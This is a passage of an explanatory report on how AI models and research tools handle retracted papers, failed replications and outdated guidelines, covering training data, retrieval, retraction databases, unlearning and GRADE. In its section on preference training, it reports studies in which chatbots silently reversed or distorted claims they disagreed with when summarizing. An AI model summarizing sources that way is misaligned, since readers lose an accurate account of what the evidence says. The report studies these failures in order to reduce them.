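If corrections behave like other rare facts, a model may have stored the fact that a psychology finding failed to replicate but still omit it when a student asks about self-control. This is an inference, and facts on Wikipedia are an easy case because developers usually train models on it. But a model may never have stored a retraction notice that appeared only on a single journal page.

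What a model learns depends only partly on repetition. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a small model through training and found that it forgot some facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer. The model learned the largest share of facts near the end of training, so the timing of a correction may matter as well as its frequency.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one, and that this can happen simply because the correct answer appears most often. If half of the documents give the correct answer and the other half are split evenly among ten wrong ones, each wrong answer appears in only 5% of documents. Outdated findings don't split up this way, because the sources that repeat them give the same wrong answer. The textbooks that relied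 on Painter, for example, all wrongly gave the number of human chromosomes as 48.

Repetition also doesn't easily explain why the models Guan and colleagues tested chose current medical guidelines much more often than earlier ones. Perhaps health websites update their pages when a guideline changes, while papers that cited an old study stay as they were.

### Knowledge that ends before the stated cutoff

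A model can know less about recent research than its stated knowledge cutoff suggests. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured which month's text each model predicted best. RedPajama, an open model whose training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, best predicted the versions from mid-2019.

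The training data explained the gap. More than 80% of its Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Web crawls pick up many old copies of articles, and deduplication software misses copies that differ slightly. Removing duplicates can even make a model's knowledge older, as it did with Pythia, another open model. Its developers had deliberately given a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times its normal weight, and a version trained without the extra copies fitted older text than the original did. Old copies of a research paper could outnumber the corrected version in the same way, though the researchers didn't test this.

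Some newer models have the same problem. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events and looked for the date at which their answers got worse. For GPT-OSS-120B, this was September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's answers got somewhat worse for events after February 2023 and much worse after December 2024, a month before its stated cutoff. For Grok-4, the date matched the stated cutoff. Some of these drops may reflect caution rather than ignorance, since Claude declined to answer nearly half of the questions about events between February 2023 and December 2024.

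Thelwall's 2026 test of GPT-OSS-120B used only papers that journals had retracted at least nine months before the model's training data ended. If Thelwall counted from the stated cutoff and the data actually ended ten months earlier, that margin would disappear. This could explain why the model missed the most recent retractions, but not why it missed the older ones.

A model may also treat the end of its training data as the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimated the year that 13 models implicitly associate with the present before they are trained as chatbots, and found that it closely matched the end of their training data. A model could therefore call a guideline current long after experts have replaced it.

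### Archives that publishers license

Some developers now buy access to journal archives. In July 2024 Informa, which owns the publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a $10 million agreement giving Microsoft access to nearly 3,000 journals for AI training. Wiley and other publishers have made similar deals. Filtering out retracted papers costs money and gives the publisher less to sell, and Informa hasn't publicly described any step for removing or labeling them. Its archive may therefore well have included them unfiltered, but confirming this would require inspecting the data.

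A licensed archive could be better than text from the open web, because journals publish retraction notices as separate articles and a complete archive should contain them. An old copy of a paper on an author's home page usually comes without a notice.

Filtering also can't catch papers that journals haven't yet retracted. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* draws on 91 papers in Dolma that journals retracted after 2024. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct gave exactly the right answer to 88% of one set of questions about these papers' claims, though the researchers had kept only questions that this model answered consistently. Llama 3 8B, which they hadn't used to choose the questions, got 85%. Some of the questions were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for part of both scores. Still, the models seem to have learned at least some of the claims, which a filter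 for retracted papers couldn't have removed before the journals acted.

### Search results that match the question

A search system usually ranks documents by how closely they match the question, not by whether their findings have held up. *Dead Science Walking* argues that a question about a claim tends to resemble abstracts that support the claim more than reports of null results, which may use different words. The paper cites evidence that authors often leave negative results out of titles and abstracts, where search tools look. It is therefore reasonable to infer that AI search favors supporting studies. This inference also fits Tay's small comparison, in which one tool's warning depended on a single word in a database record.

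*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on conflicting documents and found that they preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating the claim from the less credible source reversed the preference. This suggests that a model could be misled if a search returns ten papers repeating a classic finding and one reporting that it failed to replicate, even if that one paper is the most reliable.

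Models also seem to give more weight to dates than to reliability. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), they resolved conflicts between sources better when the sources differed in date than when they differed in stated reliability. This should usually favor corrections, which are newer than the claims they correct, but not always, because supporters of a finding keep publishing too. For example, Baumeister's 2024 defense of ego depletion is newer than all three of the large replications.

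The order of the documents can affect which one a model relies on. No model in *The SMeL Test* (2025) consistently relied on the more trustworthy of two conflicting sources. Llama models tended to rely on the one that came first, and GPT-4o often relied on the one that came last.

A model may also ignore a correction that the search has found. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that, across 31 models, memorized answers tended to override the supplied text more often in larger models and on better-known subjects. A famous but discredited finding could therefore persist in a model's answers. However, model families differed substantially, and in Ahmed's medical test a single outdated document changed most of GPT-5.5's correct answers.

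### Training models to give preferred answers

Developers often train chatbots on pairs of answers, teaching the model to favor the one labeled as better. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how this training affects summaries. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each framed as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in each pair were the same except that one made a claim the models agreed with and the other made one they didn't. A faithful summary would report either claim accurately, or add a clearly separate warning.

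Every chatbot summarized documents less faithfully when it disagreed with them. The gap ranged from about 4 to 32 percentage points and was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Tulu 3 70B, an open model with published intermediate versions, the gap grew from 4 points after training on example answers to 31 after training on preferences. On documents about sensitive subjects such as health misinformation, the share of summaries that silently reversed the source's claim rose from 6% to 47%. In a separate run without safety examples, preference training still widened the gap by 11.5 points.

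Most of the documents that the models distorted contained false claims, which there is good reason to doubt. A model that firmly believed an outdated finding might also distort a report of its correction, but the researchers didn't test this. When the models had no firm belief about a subject, as with open scientific questions, at least 87% of their summaries were faithful. The risk of distorting a correction is therefore probably greatest when the original finding was once universally accepted.

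Preference training may also lead models to tell a simple story when the evidence is mixed, but this is still conjecture. Vladika's team found that GPT-4o mostly wrote phrases like "studies have shown a positive effect" without naming a study, and suspected that preference training was the cause. Peters and Chin-Yee found that models often drop the limits on a study's findings, which is consistent with this. A direct test would compare a model's summaries of mixed evidence before and after this training.

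### The null result gap

In *Dead Science Walking*, Kargi Chauhan tries to put a number on how far the literature overstates success and how much AI might add. The null result gap is the share of published claims that papers present as successful minus the share that hold up. For psychology, Chauhan calculates

0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56.

The 0.36 is the replication rate in the 2015 project that repeated 100 psychology studies. The 0.92 is an assumption with no source. SCORE's more recent rate of 49.3% would reduce the gap to 0.43. SCORE also found that 89.6% of the results in a sample of papers were significant, and replacing 0.92 with that figure would reduce the gap further, to 0.40. SCORE's figures cover other social sciences as well as psychology.

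The literature looks more successful than it is, but the gap has no single correct size because it depends heavily on what counts as holding up. With 89.6% as the starting share, the gap is 0.61 under SCORE's strictest definition and 0.15 under its most generous one.

Chauhan then imagines an AI system that searches the literature, writes up hypotheses and grades its own work. Each step gets a multiplier for how much it favors positive evidence, and the product is the "amplification index":

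1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 2.18.

Chauhan chose these multipliers rather than measuring them, and calls them first-order estimates. The paper also multiplies the result by the psychology gap (0.56 × 2.18 = 1.22) and uses the same name and symbol for the result before and after this step.

We can't tell from either number how much the gap would grow. If 36% of claims hold up and a system presents every claim as successful, the gap is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, only 1.14 times the original 0.56. Chauhan says the index isn't a probability, but doesn't explain what a value of 2.18 would look like in a system's output.

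The evidence behind the multipliers also doesn't support them well. The 1.4 for search draws partly on a study in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results. That selection helps create the gap, so the calculation counts it twice. The 1.2 for grading draws partly on models' tendency to prefer whichever of two answers they see first, which could favor a cautious answer as easily as a bold one. The definition also requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the index could never show that a system had reduced the gap, even if the system deliberately searched for failed replications.

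The underlying worry is still reasonable, because small biases in the same direction can add up. A system could reach a bad conclusion without inventing anything. For example, it could find only the early papers on ego depletion, summarize them accurately and approve its own proposal for a self-control program.

### When model-written reviews become training text

If a model writes a review that presents ego depletion as settled, and a journal publishes it, later models trained on that review see one more paper endorsing the claim. Chauhan adds that AI systems might cite one another's output as if it were independent confirmation.

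Researchers have observed parts of this loop. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, reported 100 invented citations in 51 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, according to *Dead Science Walking*. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* (2025) reports that the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" got past reviewers and editors at several journals. The AI Incident Database lists the case as suspected contamination of AI training data. False text can apparently reach models' answers too, since some models have described "Bixonimania", an invented disease, as real.

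None of these cases shows a discredited finding passing from a model's answer into a published paper and then into a later model's answers. Chauhan's prediction that the distortion would grow with each round relies on experiments in which models trained repeatedly on their own output lost the rarer parts of the original data. Failed replications could disappear in the same way, but the comparison is loose because the scientific literature keeps its older papers as new ones arrive.

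The loop could help if model-written reviews mention failures more often than scientists do. ChatGPT-4o did so when asked about individual retracted stem cell papers. But a review covers a whole topic, and every tool that Labenbacher's group tested presented some retracted articles without a warning in its topic overviews.

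## Do search, dates and retraction records fix the problem?

Search gives a model newer evidence than its training did, but it also returns old evidence, and models often can't use dates to choose between the two. They do much better when a document is labeled as retracted or superseded. This only helps if someone has added the label and the search tool passes it to the model.

### When search returns the old answer too

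*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a search finds both a current and an outdated version of the same fact. Its roughly 96,000 questions cover facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from 2024. Three open models used supplied passages to answer a sample of 10,000 questions. The prompt gave the current date and each passage's last edit date, and told the models to rely on the most current information.

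The scores below are the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with "I don't know" counting as zero. The irrelevant passages resembled the question but didn't contain the answer.

| Passages supplied | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct, six irrelevant | 88.0 | 80.9 | 70.2 |
| One correct, one outdated, five irrelevant | 63.9 | 49.2 | 33.4 |
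| The same, newest first | 75.1 | 32.5 | −2.8 |
| The same, newest last | 51.2 | 39.9 | 44.0 |

The first two rows list the passages by relevance. Irrelevant passages did little harm, since Llama 3.1 70B scored 89.1 with one of them and 88.0 with six. Replacing one of the six with an outdated passage lowered its score by another 24 points.

Putting the newest passage first helped the largest model but made Qwen 2.5 7B give more wrong answers than right ones. Sorting search results by date could therefore improve one model's answers and worsen another's.

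Another option is to have the search engine filter out outdated pages. In an ordinary search, the top five results included a correct page for 87% of the questions and an outdated one for 88%. When Ouyang and colleagues made the engine favor recent pages, the share of questions with an outdated page fell to 50%, but the share with a correct page fell too, to 70%. Presumably, recent pages on other subjects pushed some correct pages out of the top five.

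This may still be a good tradeoff. The models mostly responded that they didn't know when the search found neither version, but they often gave a confident wrong answer when it found only the outdated one.

These results may exaggerate the difficulty for research, because two versions of a Wikipedia page are nearly identical, while a paper usually differs a lot from the one that replaces it. The three models are also old, but newer models have the same weakness. In Ahmed and colleagues' medical test, one outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 answers that GPT-5.5 had gotten right without it.

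That is probably close to a worst case, because the study's standard prompt labeled the outdated document "most current" and told the model to follow it over what it had learned in training. With a neutral heading and no such instruction, an outdated document overturned 30% of correct answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model. The open models followed a current document in 97% to 100% of trials, so search helps a lot when it returns the right document.

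### Do dates help?

Dates can influence a model more than they should. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested how seven language models rerank search results. Each model ranked 100 passages by relevance to a question. The researchers then added an invented publication date to each passage and asked the model to rank them again. They dated the last passage January 1, 2025, and made each of the others one year older than the passage ranked just below it, so the top passage appeared to be from 1926.

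One passage moved 95 places. The mean year of the top ten rose most for Llama 3 8B, by 4.78 years. Larger models were less affected, and GPT-4o's top ten became about 1.4 years newer.

These effects are smaller than they sound. The 95-place move was the largest among thousands of passages, while the average passage moved about two to five places. If a model had ranked purely by date, the mean year of the top ten would have risen by 90. Replacing the tenth passage with one from about 58th place would raise it by 4.78.

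The design also can't fully separate the effect of dates from ordinary reshuffling. The top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that entered it would make it newer, even if the model ignored dates. Some reshuffling was likely because the second ranking started from a different order than the first. Ranking the passages a second time without dates would have shown how much reshuffling to expect without them.

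In a second experiment, which kept the order fixed, four open models chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and up to 25% of the choices reversed on average. Dates probably sway these models, but a version that gave the newer date to the passage the model first chose would be more convincing.

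A document can also have several dates, and models may use the wrong one. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page. Each version came with the date of its last edit and the date someone had supposedly collected it.

One example question is which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on July 16, 2025. The answer is the Columbus Blue Jackets in the 2024 version of the text and the Boston Bruins in the July 2025 version. The researchers labeled one version as collected on July 16 and the other on July 17, then swapped the dates. The swap should make no difference, since a collection date doesn't show when the text changed.

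When the older version of a page had the collection date that matched the question's date, the accuracy of five open models fell by 38 to 51 percentage points across 595 pages. Telling the models not to choose by collection date barely helped. The drop nearly disappeared when both collection dates were months after the question's date.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 points on a smaller set of 128 pages, too little to distinguish from zero. Letting Qwen3.5 reason before answering cut its loss from 30 points to 11. The leading models of late 2026 therefore seem to avoid most of this error, but a search tool that uses a small, cheap model may not. An old copy of a retracted paper could have yesterday's date just because the tool downloaded it then.

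### Always preferring the newest source

A developer who worries about outdated answers could build a preference for new documents into the search itself. Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, proposes such a system, mainly for company records. It ranks documents by

score = 0.35 × similarity + 0.25 × freshness + 0.25 × confidence + 0.15 × connections,

where similarity measures how well the document matches the question, and connections rewards links to other documents. Freshness is 2^(−age/30), with age in days, so it halves every 30 days. Confidence starts at a level set by the type of source and halves at the same rate, unless people use the document or approve of it.

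Suppose someone searches for research on smoking and lung cancer. Doll and Hill's 1950 paper matches very well, with a similarity of 0.9, but its freshness and confidence are practically zero. It scores about 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.32. A month-old email has a similarity of only 0.6, and emails start with a confidence of 0.5. It scores

0.35 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.40.

The email ranks higher even if the paper gets the largest possible bonus for connections, which would add less than 0.05. The formula treats a paper from two years ago as no fresher than one from 1950. Xu does recommend giving similarity more weight in fields where facts are stable, and the 30-day default may suit a company's price list.

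A slower decay would be less absurd but would still treat age as a sign of error. It would help with the peanut advice, where the 2015 trial was newer and better. But small studies and commentaries appear far more often than large trials, so the newest document on a question is usually not the best evidence. On ego depletion, it would favor Baumeister's 2024 defense of the theory. The rule works best for successive versions of one document, such as a guideline that a medical society updates every few years.

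### Labels that say what has been replaced

Models are much better at taking a document's status into account when the prompt states it. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 recommendations that experts had withdrawn on a known date. They showed models the same old document twice, once with a question dated before the withdrawal and once with a question dated after it. When the prompt gave only the dates, the models changed their answers little. When it also stated when the old recommendation stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in at least 47. Smaller models improved less.

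Gracia found much the same with 59 errors that the European Union had corrected in its laws. Gracia gave five models the original and corrected passages side by side and asked them to choose the one that applies. Without labels, they chose the corrected text 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When labels gave each passage's date and identified one as the correction, those four were right at least 99% of the time, but Mistral 7B was right only 65% of the time.

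Gracia points out that the labeled version is easy because the label reveals the answer. This also makes labels appealing as a remedy, since a model that reads "corrected" doesn't have to work out which text is better.

However, someone has to supply the label. Ahmed and colleagues also tried reordering search results by a mix of relevance, date and signs that a newer document had replaced an older one. With accurate dates, the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could move outdated documents higher in the results. Most research findings have no recorded end date, but there are public records of retractions.

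### How a retraction notice travels

When a paper is retracted, the publisher first posts a notice on the journal's website. The publisher should also report the retraction to Crossref, which registers papers' DOIs (permanent identifying codes). PubMed separately labels the retracted paper and its notice. Retraction Watch's staff search publishers' sites, PubMed and other sources for notices and enter each one in a database by hand.

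Crossref bought the Retraction Watch database in September 2023 and made it free to use. Crossref says the database is updated every working day. It now also includes the entries in the data it offers to other software, where it says it tags each retraction as coming from the publisher or from Retraction Watch. OpenAlex, a free catalog of research that many search tools use, also takes retraction data from Retraction Watch.

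A notice can get lost at each step. Publishers often didn't report retractions. In September 2023 they had registered just under 14,000 with Crossref, while Retraction Watch had recorded 43,000, according to Science Editor (2024). Combining the two sources closed much of that gap. Records of expressions of concern and corrections are still less complete than records of retractions, so a tool that relies on them may miss an unresolved warning.

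Retraction records also differ between databases. In August 2026, Tesseract Academy's *Science has no Shepard's* (2026) compared Crossref, Retraction Watch, OpenAlex and Europe PMC, which carries PubMed's retraction labels. It found 137,243 documents listed as retracted in at least one of the four, but only 19% of those were listed as retracted in all four.

Part of the reason is that OpenAlex wrongly marks about 95% of retraction notices as retracted papers, which adds about 40,000 documents to the total. Without them, all four sources would agree on about 27% of the documents. Europe PMC also concentrates on the life sciences, so it would not list many of the retracted papers in engineering or economics.

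Missed retractions matter more to someone who wants to avoid retracted papers, and OpenAlex misses few. Of the 20,779 retracted papers that Tesseract Academy found in OpenAlex, only 22 lacked a flag. Gracia found flags on 392 of 397 retracted papers. A search tool that checked OpenAlex should therefore catch nearly every retraction that Retraction Watch lists.

However, a tool that removes everything OpenAlex flags would also remove most of the retraction notices. If the model then found an unmarked copy of a retracted paper on a university website, it would not have the notice showing that the paper was retracted.

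Filtering out retracted papers can also remove sound work if the retraction records are wrong. Portenoy (2024) told OpenAlex users in *Retractions data update* that, until March 2024, the database had marked about 2,300 papers as retracted when journals had only corrected them or expressed concern. OpenAlex has since fixed the error, which Hauschke and Nazarovets (2025) describe in *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex*.

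Spelling mistakes also hide a few retractions. One publisher registered a paper's status as "retration", so software that searches for "retraction" misses it, even though the paper's title begins with "RETRACTED". Only 365 of about 476,000 status records have an invalid value of any kind, so this is a minor problem.

Gaps between retraction records matter more. Tesseract Academy found 20,458 papers that Crossref's data marked as retracted but Retraction Watch didn't list, and 1,798 that Retraction Watch listed but Crossref's data didn't mark. A tool that checks only one of the two may therefore miss some retractions.

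### What search tools do with the records

In June 2025, journalists tested four AI research tools with questions based on the 21 retracted papers about medical imaging that Weikuan Gu's team had used with ChatGPT. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) reports that Consensus cited 18 of them, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without mentioning a retraction.

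Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources. In a second test that August, it cited only 5 of the 21. "Until recently, we didn't have great retraction data in our search engine," its cofounder Christian Salem told MIT Technology Review.

This is the best evidence that retraction records improve a real product, though it is a single before-and-after test on papers that had already drawn attention. Much of the problem remains. Five in 21 is still 24%, and in Labenbacher's test from the same summer, Consensus presented 6 of 15 retracted articles in topic overviews without a warning. Some of those answers may predate the new data.

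Elicit said it removed papers that OpenAlex flagged as retracted and was still gathering other sources of retraction data. Ai2 said its tool didn't automatically detect or remove retracted papers. Perplexity said it doesn't claim to be 100% accurate. These answers are from 2025, and the tools may have changed since.

Tay's comparison of a famous retraction and an obscure one suggests that a tool without good records may detect a retraction only because other people have written about it. Elicit flagged the famous retraction but couldn't find the obscure paper, so it's unclear whether it would have flagged that one.

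An AI assistant can also leave out a retraction that its own search page records. The search page of scite, another research tool, correctly labeled both of Tay's papers as retracted. But its AI assistant summarized the famous one without a warning, and did the same with the obscure one once Tay had forced it to use that paper.

The obscure paper was strangely hard to find in both scite's assistant and SciSpace. Tay suspects that some tools rank retracted papers much lower, and that the famous paper still appeared because its many citations outweighed the penalty. If so, the penalty works worst for the papers people are most likely to encounter. This is speculation based on two papers, but it would be easy to test with more.

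Some developers let the model check retraction records directly. *retractionwatch-mcp* (2026) describes free software that connects an AI agent to the Retraction Watch data. The agent can look up one paper, screen a list, or check an author's record. This should be far more reliable than asking a model to identify retractions from memory, which Thelwall found models can rarely do.

The developers tested it on Wakefield's paper about vaccines and autism. The test shows that the connection works, but many models can already describe the Wakefield case without looking it up. A more useful test would measure how often an agent checks when a user asks an ordinary question about a topic, and whether it mentions what it finds.

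### Records of replications

A tool could look up failed replications in the same way if someone kept a good record of them. FORRT, a network of researchers who promote open and reproducible research, runs a replication atlas with a page for each original study. Each page lists the known replications and whether they succeeded, failed or had mixed results.

FORRT's entry *AI-Mediated Communication* covers a 2019 study by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues. It lists one replication, from a 2023 paper on student replication projects, and records the outcome as "mixed". It also quotes the replication report's statement that overall accuracy was "very close to the original". A model would describe the finding as in some doubt if it read only the label, but as having held up if it read only the quotation. It would need to read the 2023 paper to find out what did and didn't replicate.

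A list of retractions is easier to use than a record of replications because a journal either has or hasn't retracted a paper. Whether a finding replicated can depend on the definition of success, so a record of replications has to show how large the effects were and how the new study differed from the old one.

The atlas can't help with findings that nobody has retested, which are the majority. A search tool would have to tell users that a missing entry means "not tested, as far as we know" rather than "no problems found". It isn't clear whether any AI assistant uses the atlas yet. Even a partial record could help with famous cases like ego depletion, where failed replications exist but most papers that cite the original finding don't mention them.

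### Removing claims from the model

All these remedies leave the discredited claim in the model's weights. Researchers have tried to remove such claims by further training, a method called unlearning. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* tests unlearning on claims from computer science, medicine and 91 retracted papers.

For each claim, the researchers wrote two sets of questions in different formats. They trained a model to stop giving the right answers to one set and then tested it on both. If the model had really lost the claim, it should do badly on both sets.

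Usually it didn't. The training had mostly taught OLMo-3-7B-Instruct to avoid certain answers to certain questions. On the retracted papers, its exact-match accuracy fell from 88% to 45% on the questions used in training, but only from 85% to 78% on the other set.

One method lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on both sets, from 85% to 33% on the trained questions and from 76% to 13% on the others. But the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge also fell, from 65% to 51%. The 13% is suspiciously low, because the published example questions all offer a choice of answers, so a model that had only forgotten the claim should still guess some correctly. Perhaps the model had learned to choose wrong answers or to ignore the expected format.

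Both models are small, and other methods may work better on larger ones. Even perfect unlearning would be an odd remedy for retractions, though. Journals issue thousands a year, and each would require more training. A retracted paper's claim may also be true, as the TIGIT claim may be. A model that had unlearned Wakefield's claim about vaccines also couldn't explain to a worried parent why the claim is wrong.

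It would be better for the model to learn that the journal retracted the paper. Gracia suggests that the people who assemble training data link each document to any correction or retraction notice. They could then remove or label the affected documents. Labels work well in a prompt, but Gracia didn't test whether they work in training data.

### Leave the paper out or show a warning?

Once a tool has identified a paper as retracted, it can exclude the paper or show it with a warning. Wikipedia's editors face the same choice. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) counts a citation as corrected if editors have removed it or mentioned the retraction in the article's main text. A note in the reference list doesn't count, because people reading the main text may never see it. Readers of an AI answer may likewise miss a small "retracted" badge in its list of sources.

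Scopus AI and Web of Science Research Assistant exclude retracted papers, according to Tay. But Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, says in *Retraction awareness* (2025) that its products as a whole highlight retraction information so that researchers can recognize it.

Excluding retracted papers from search results is safer for an ordinary question about a topic. The model can't misuse a paper it never receives, and the user rarely needs to know the paper exists. But exclusion fails if the user has already read the retracted paper and wants to know whether to believe it. If the answer doesn't mention the paper, that person could think the tool missed it. Reviews that relied on the paper before its retraction also stay in the search results.

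A warning handles those cases better, but only if the model includes it. Tay recommends excluding retracted papers by default and offering a mode that shows them, for instance to someone studying a field's history. In that mode, ordinary software would mark each retracted citation, so the warning wouldn't depend on the model. The model would also receive the retraction notice, so it could explain why the paper was retracted.

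*Dead Science Walking* proposes a score for AI research systems that accepts either approach:

R = 1 − (retracted papers used as support without a warning) / (all citations used as support).

An answer scores 0.95 if one of its 20 supporting citations is to a retracted paper and it doesn't warn the reader. It scores 1 if it mentions the retraction or leaves the paper out. Discussing the paper as history does not lower the score.

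The score is easy to calculate from public records, but it treats all citations as equally important. An answer whose whole conclusion rests on the retracted paper gets the same 0.95 as one that cites it for a minor detail. A system could also raise its score by adding sound references without fixing the error. The paper itself warns that a high score means little on ordinary questions, because retracted papers are rare, and says the score is most useful for contested subjects.

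When a user uploads a retracted paper to be summarized, the tool can't leave it out, so it needs to warn the user. Chatbots may not mention a retraction even when it is stamped on every page. Tay suggests that the software find the paper's DOI in the file, look it up in the retraction records, and warn the user if the paper has been retracted, even if the PDF has no stamp.

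## How should a summary weigh the age and quality of evidence?

A system that has a paper's date, retraction status and replication record must still decide how much each should change its conclusion. Age alone should usually change it little. The quality of the original evidence matters more, as does any change in the thing studied since the research was done.

### What a study's age reveals

Euclid proved more than 2,000 years ago that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and his proof is still valid. Unless a computer has checked a proof, age even counts slightly in its favor, because more people have had time to find a mistake. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a gap in it.

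Survey results can go out of date even when the survey was done well. In 1958, only 4% of Americans told Gallup pollsters that they approved of marriage between Black and white people, and in 2021, 94% did. The 1958 survey is still good evidence of what Americans thought then, but not of what they think today.

Drug trials fall in between. In the early 1980s, trials found that beta-blockers, which slow the heart, reduced deaths after a heart attack, and the drugs became standard treatment. Doctors have since learned to reopen blocked arteries quickly and have better drugs to prevent a second attack. Kristensen, Rossello and colleagues (2025), in *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction*, pooled five recent trials of 17,801 patients whose hearts still pumped normally. Over about three and a half years, 8.1% of those assigned to beta-blockers died, had another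 heart attack or developed heart failure, compared with 8.3% of the others.

The old trials may well have been right about their own patients, and they are still right about some patients today. *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure* describes a pooled analysis of 1,885 patients whose hearts pumped slightly less well than normal. Of those taking beta-blockers, 11% had one of the same three outcomes, compared with 14% of those not taking them. The new trials narrowed the old finding but didn't refute it, so a summary claiming that beta-blockers don't help after a heart attack would be wrong too.

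Good evidence can also become outdated quickly. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, give the example of two antibody treatments for Covid-19. Randomized trials in 2020 and 2021 found that they reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variant spread, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies were much worse at neutralizing it. The guideline panel recommended strongly against the treatments, although nobody had tested them in patients with the new variant. The original trials were perhaps two years old by then and had no known flaws.

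### How long do reviews stay current?

Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, followed 100 medical reviews published between 1995 and 2005. They looked for signals that a review needed updating, such as new evidence of harm or new trials that changed a main effect by at least half. The median time to such a signal was 5.5 years, but 23% of the reviews had one within two years, and 7% already had one when they were published.

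These figures roughly fit a steady rate, with about 12% of the still-current reviews going out of date each year. If that's right, reviews don't suddenly become outdated at a particular age. A rule to ignore reviews more than five years old would exclude many that are still current and keep some that were outdated when they were published.

The topic matters more. Reviews of heart disease went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of others. The date of the last literature search is a better guide to whether a review is current than the date of publication. Within a year of the search, only 4% of the reviews showed a signal that they were out of date, compared with 15% within a year of publication, because reviews are often published long after the search.

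A signal doesn't necessarily mean the conclusion is wrong. Bashir, Surian and Dunn (2018), in *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*, examined 682 Cochrane reviews from 2010 and found that 43% had been updated by June 2017. Of the 204 updates with a pooled analysis of a main outcome, 77 added new trials and only 8 changed their conclusion.

That 4% could be too low, since nobody knows what updates of the other reviews would have found. The eight reviews whose conclusions changed had also gone longer without an update, a median of 48 months compared with 33 for the rest. Vladika's team found a changed verdict for 512 of 1,535 Cochrane questions, a far higher rate, but over periods of up to 24 years and using labels assigned by a language model. Most old reviews are probably still right, but a summary should give the search date of each one it cites.

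### Grading certainty

Cochrane and many guideline panels grade certainty of evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome separately as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomized trials start at high and other studies of treatments start at low, because without randomization, people who get a treatment often differ in other ways from people who don't.

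Reviewers can then lower the grade for five reasons. The table applies them to deaths in four recent beta-blocker trials with 19,826 patients, which Chinnatambi, Sakowski and colleagues (2026) pooled in *Treatment Effect of Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction*. About 4.0% of patients assigned to beta-blockers died, compared with 4.1% of those who were not.

| Reason to lower the grade | What reviewers ask | Deaths in the beta-blocker trials |
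|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Could flaws in the studies have distorted the result? | Doctors knew who was taking the drug, but deaths are hard to miscount. Probably no change. |
| Inconsistency | Do the studies disagree by more than chance would explain? | The results were similar. No change. |
| Indirectness | Do the patients, treatments and outcomes match the question? | The patients were recent and had modern care. No change. |
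| Publication bias | Are studies with unwelcome results likely to be missing? | Nothing suggests it, though four trials are too few for a statistical check. No change. |
| Imprecision | Could the true effect be different enough to matter? | The 95% confidence interval runs from 14% fewer deaths to 13% more. Arguably down one level. |

Chinnatambi and colleagues didn't lower the grade for any of these reasons and rated the certainty as high, but moderate seems at least as defensible. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, in a 2025 article on imprecision, advise lowering the grade when the confidence interval includes both important and unimportant effects. Elsewhere in their paper, Chinnatambi and colleagues treat a 10% reduction as the smallest that would matter to patients, and their interval includes a 14% reduction, which would prevent about six deaths per 1,000 patients. In a separate analysis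 in the same paper, they counted the evidence on deaths as conclusive, so the rating is a judgment call.

The risk of bias is also debatable. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that doctors who know which patients are untreated may give them more of other effective treatments. This could hide a real benefit even when the outcome is death. The paper identifies this as a particular danger in heart failure trials.

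An old study can be marked down for indirectness if patients or treatments have changed since it was done, but age itself isn't one of the five reasons for lowering a rating. The 1980s trials would be rated at least one level lower as evidence about today's patients with normal heart function, though they wouldn't be marked down as evidence about patients in 1985.

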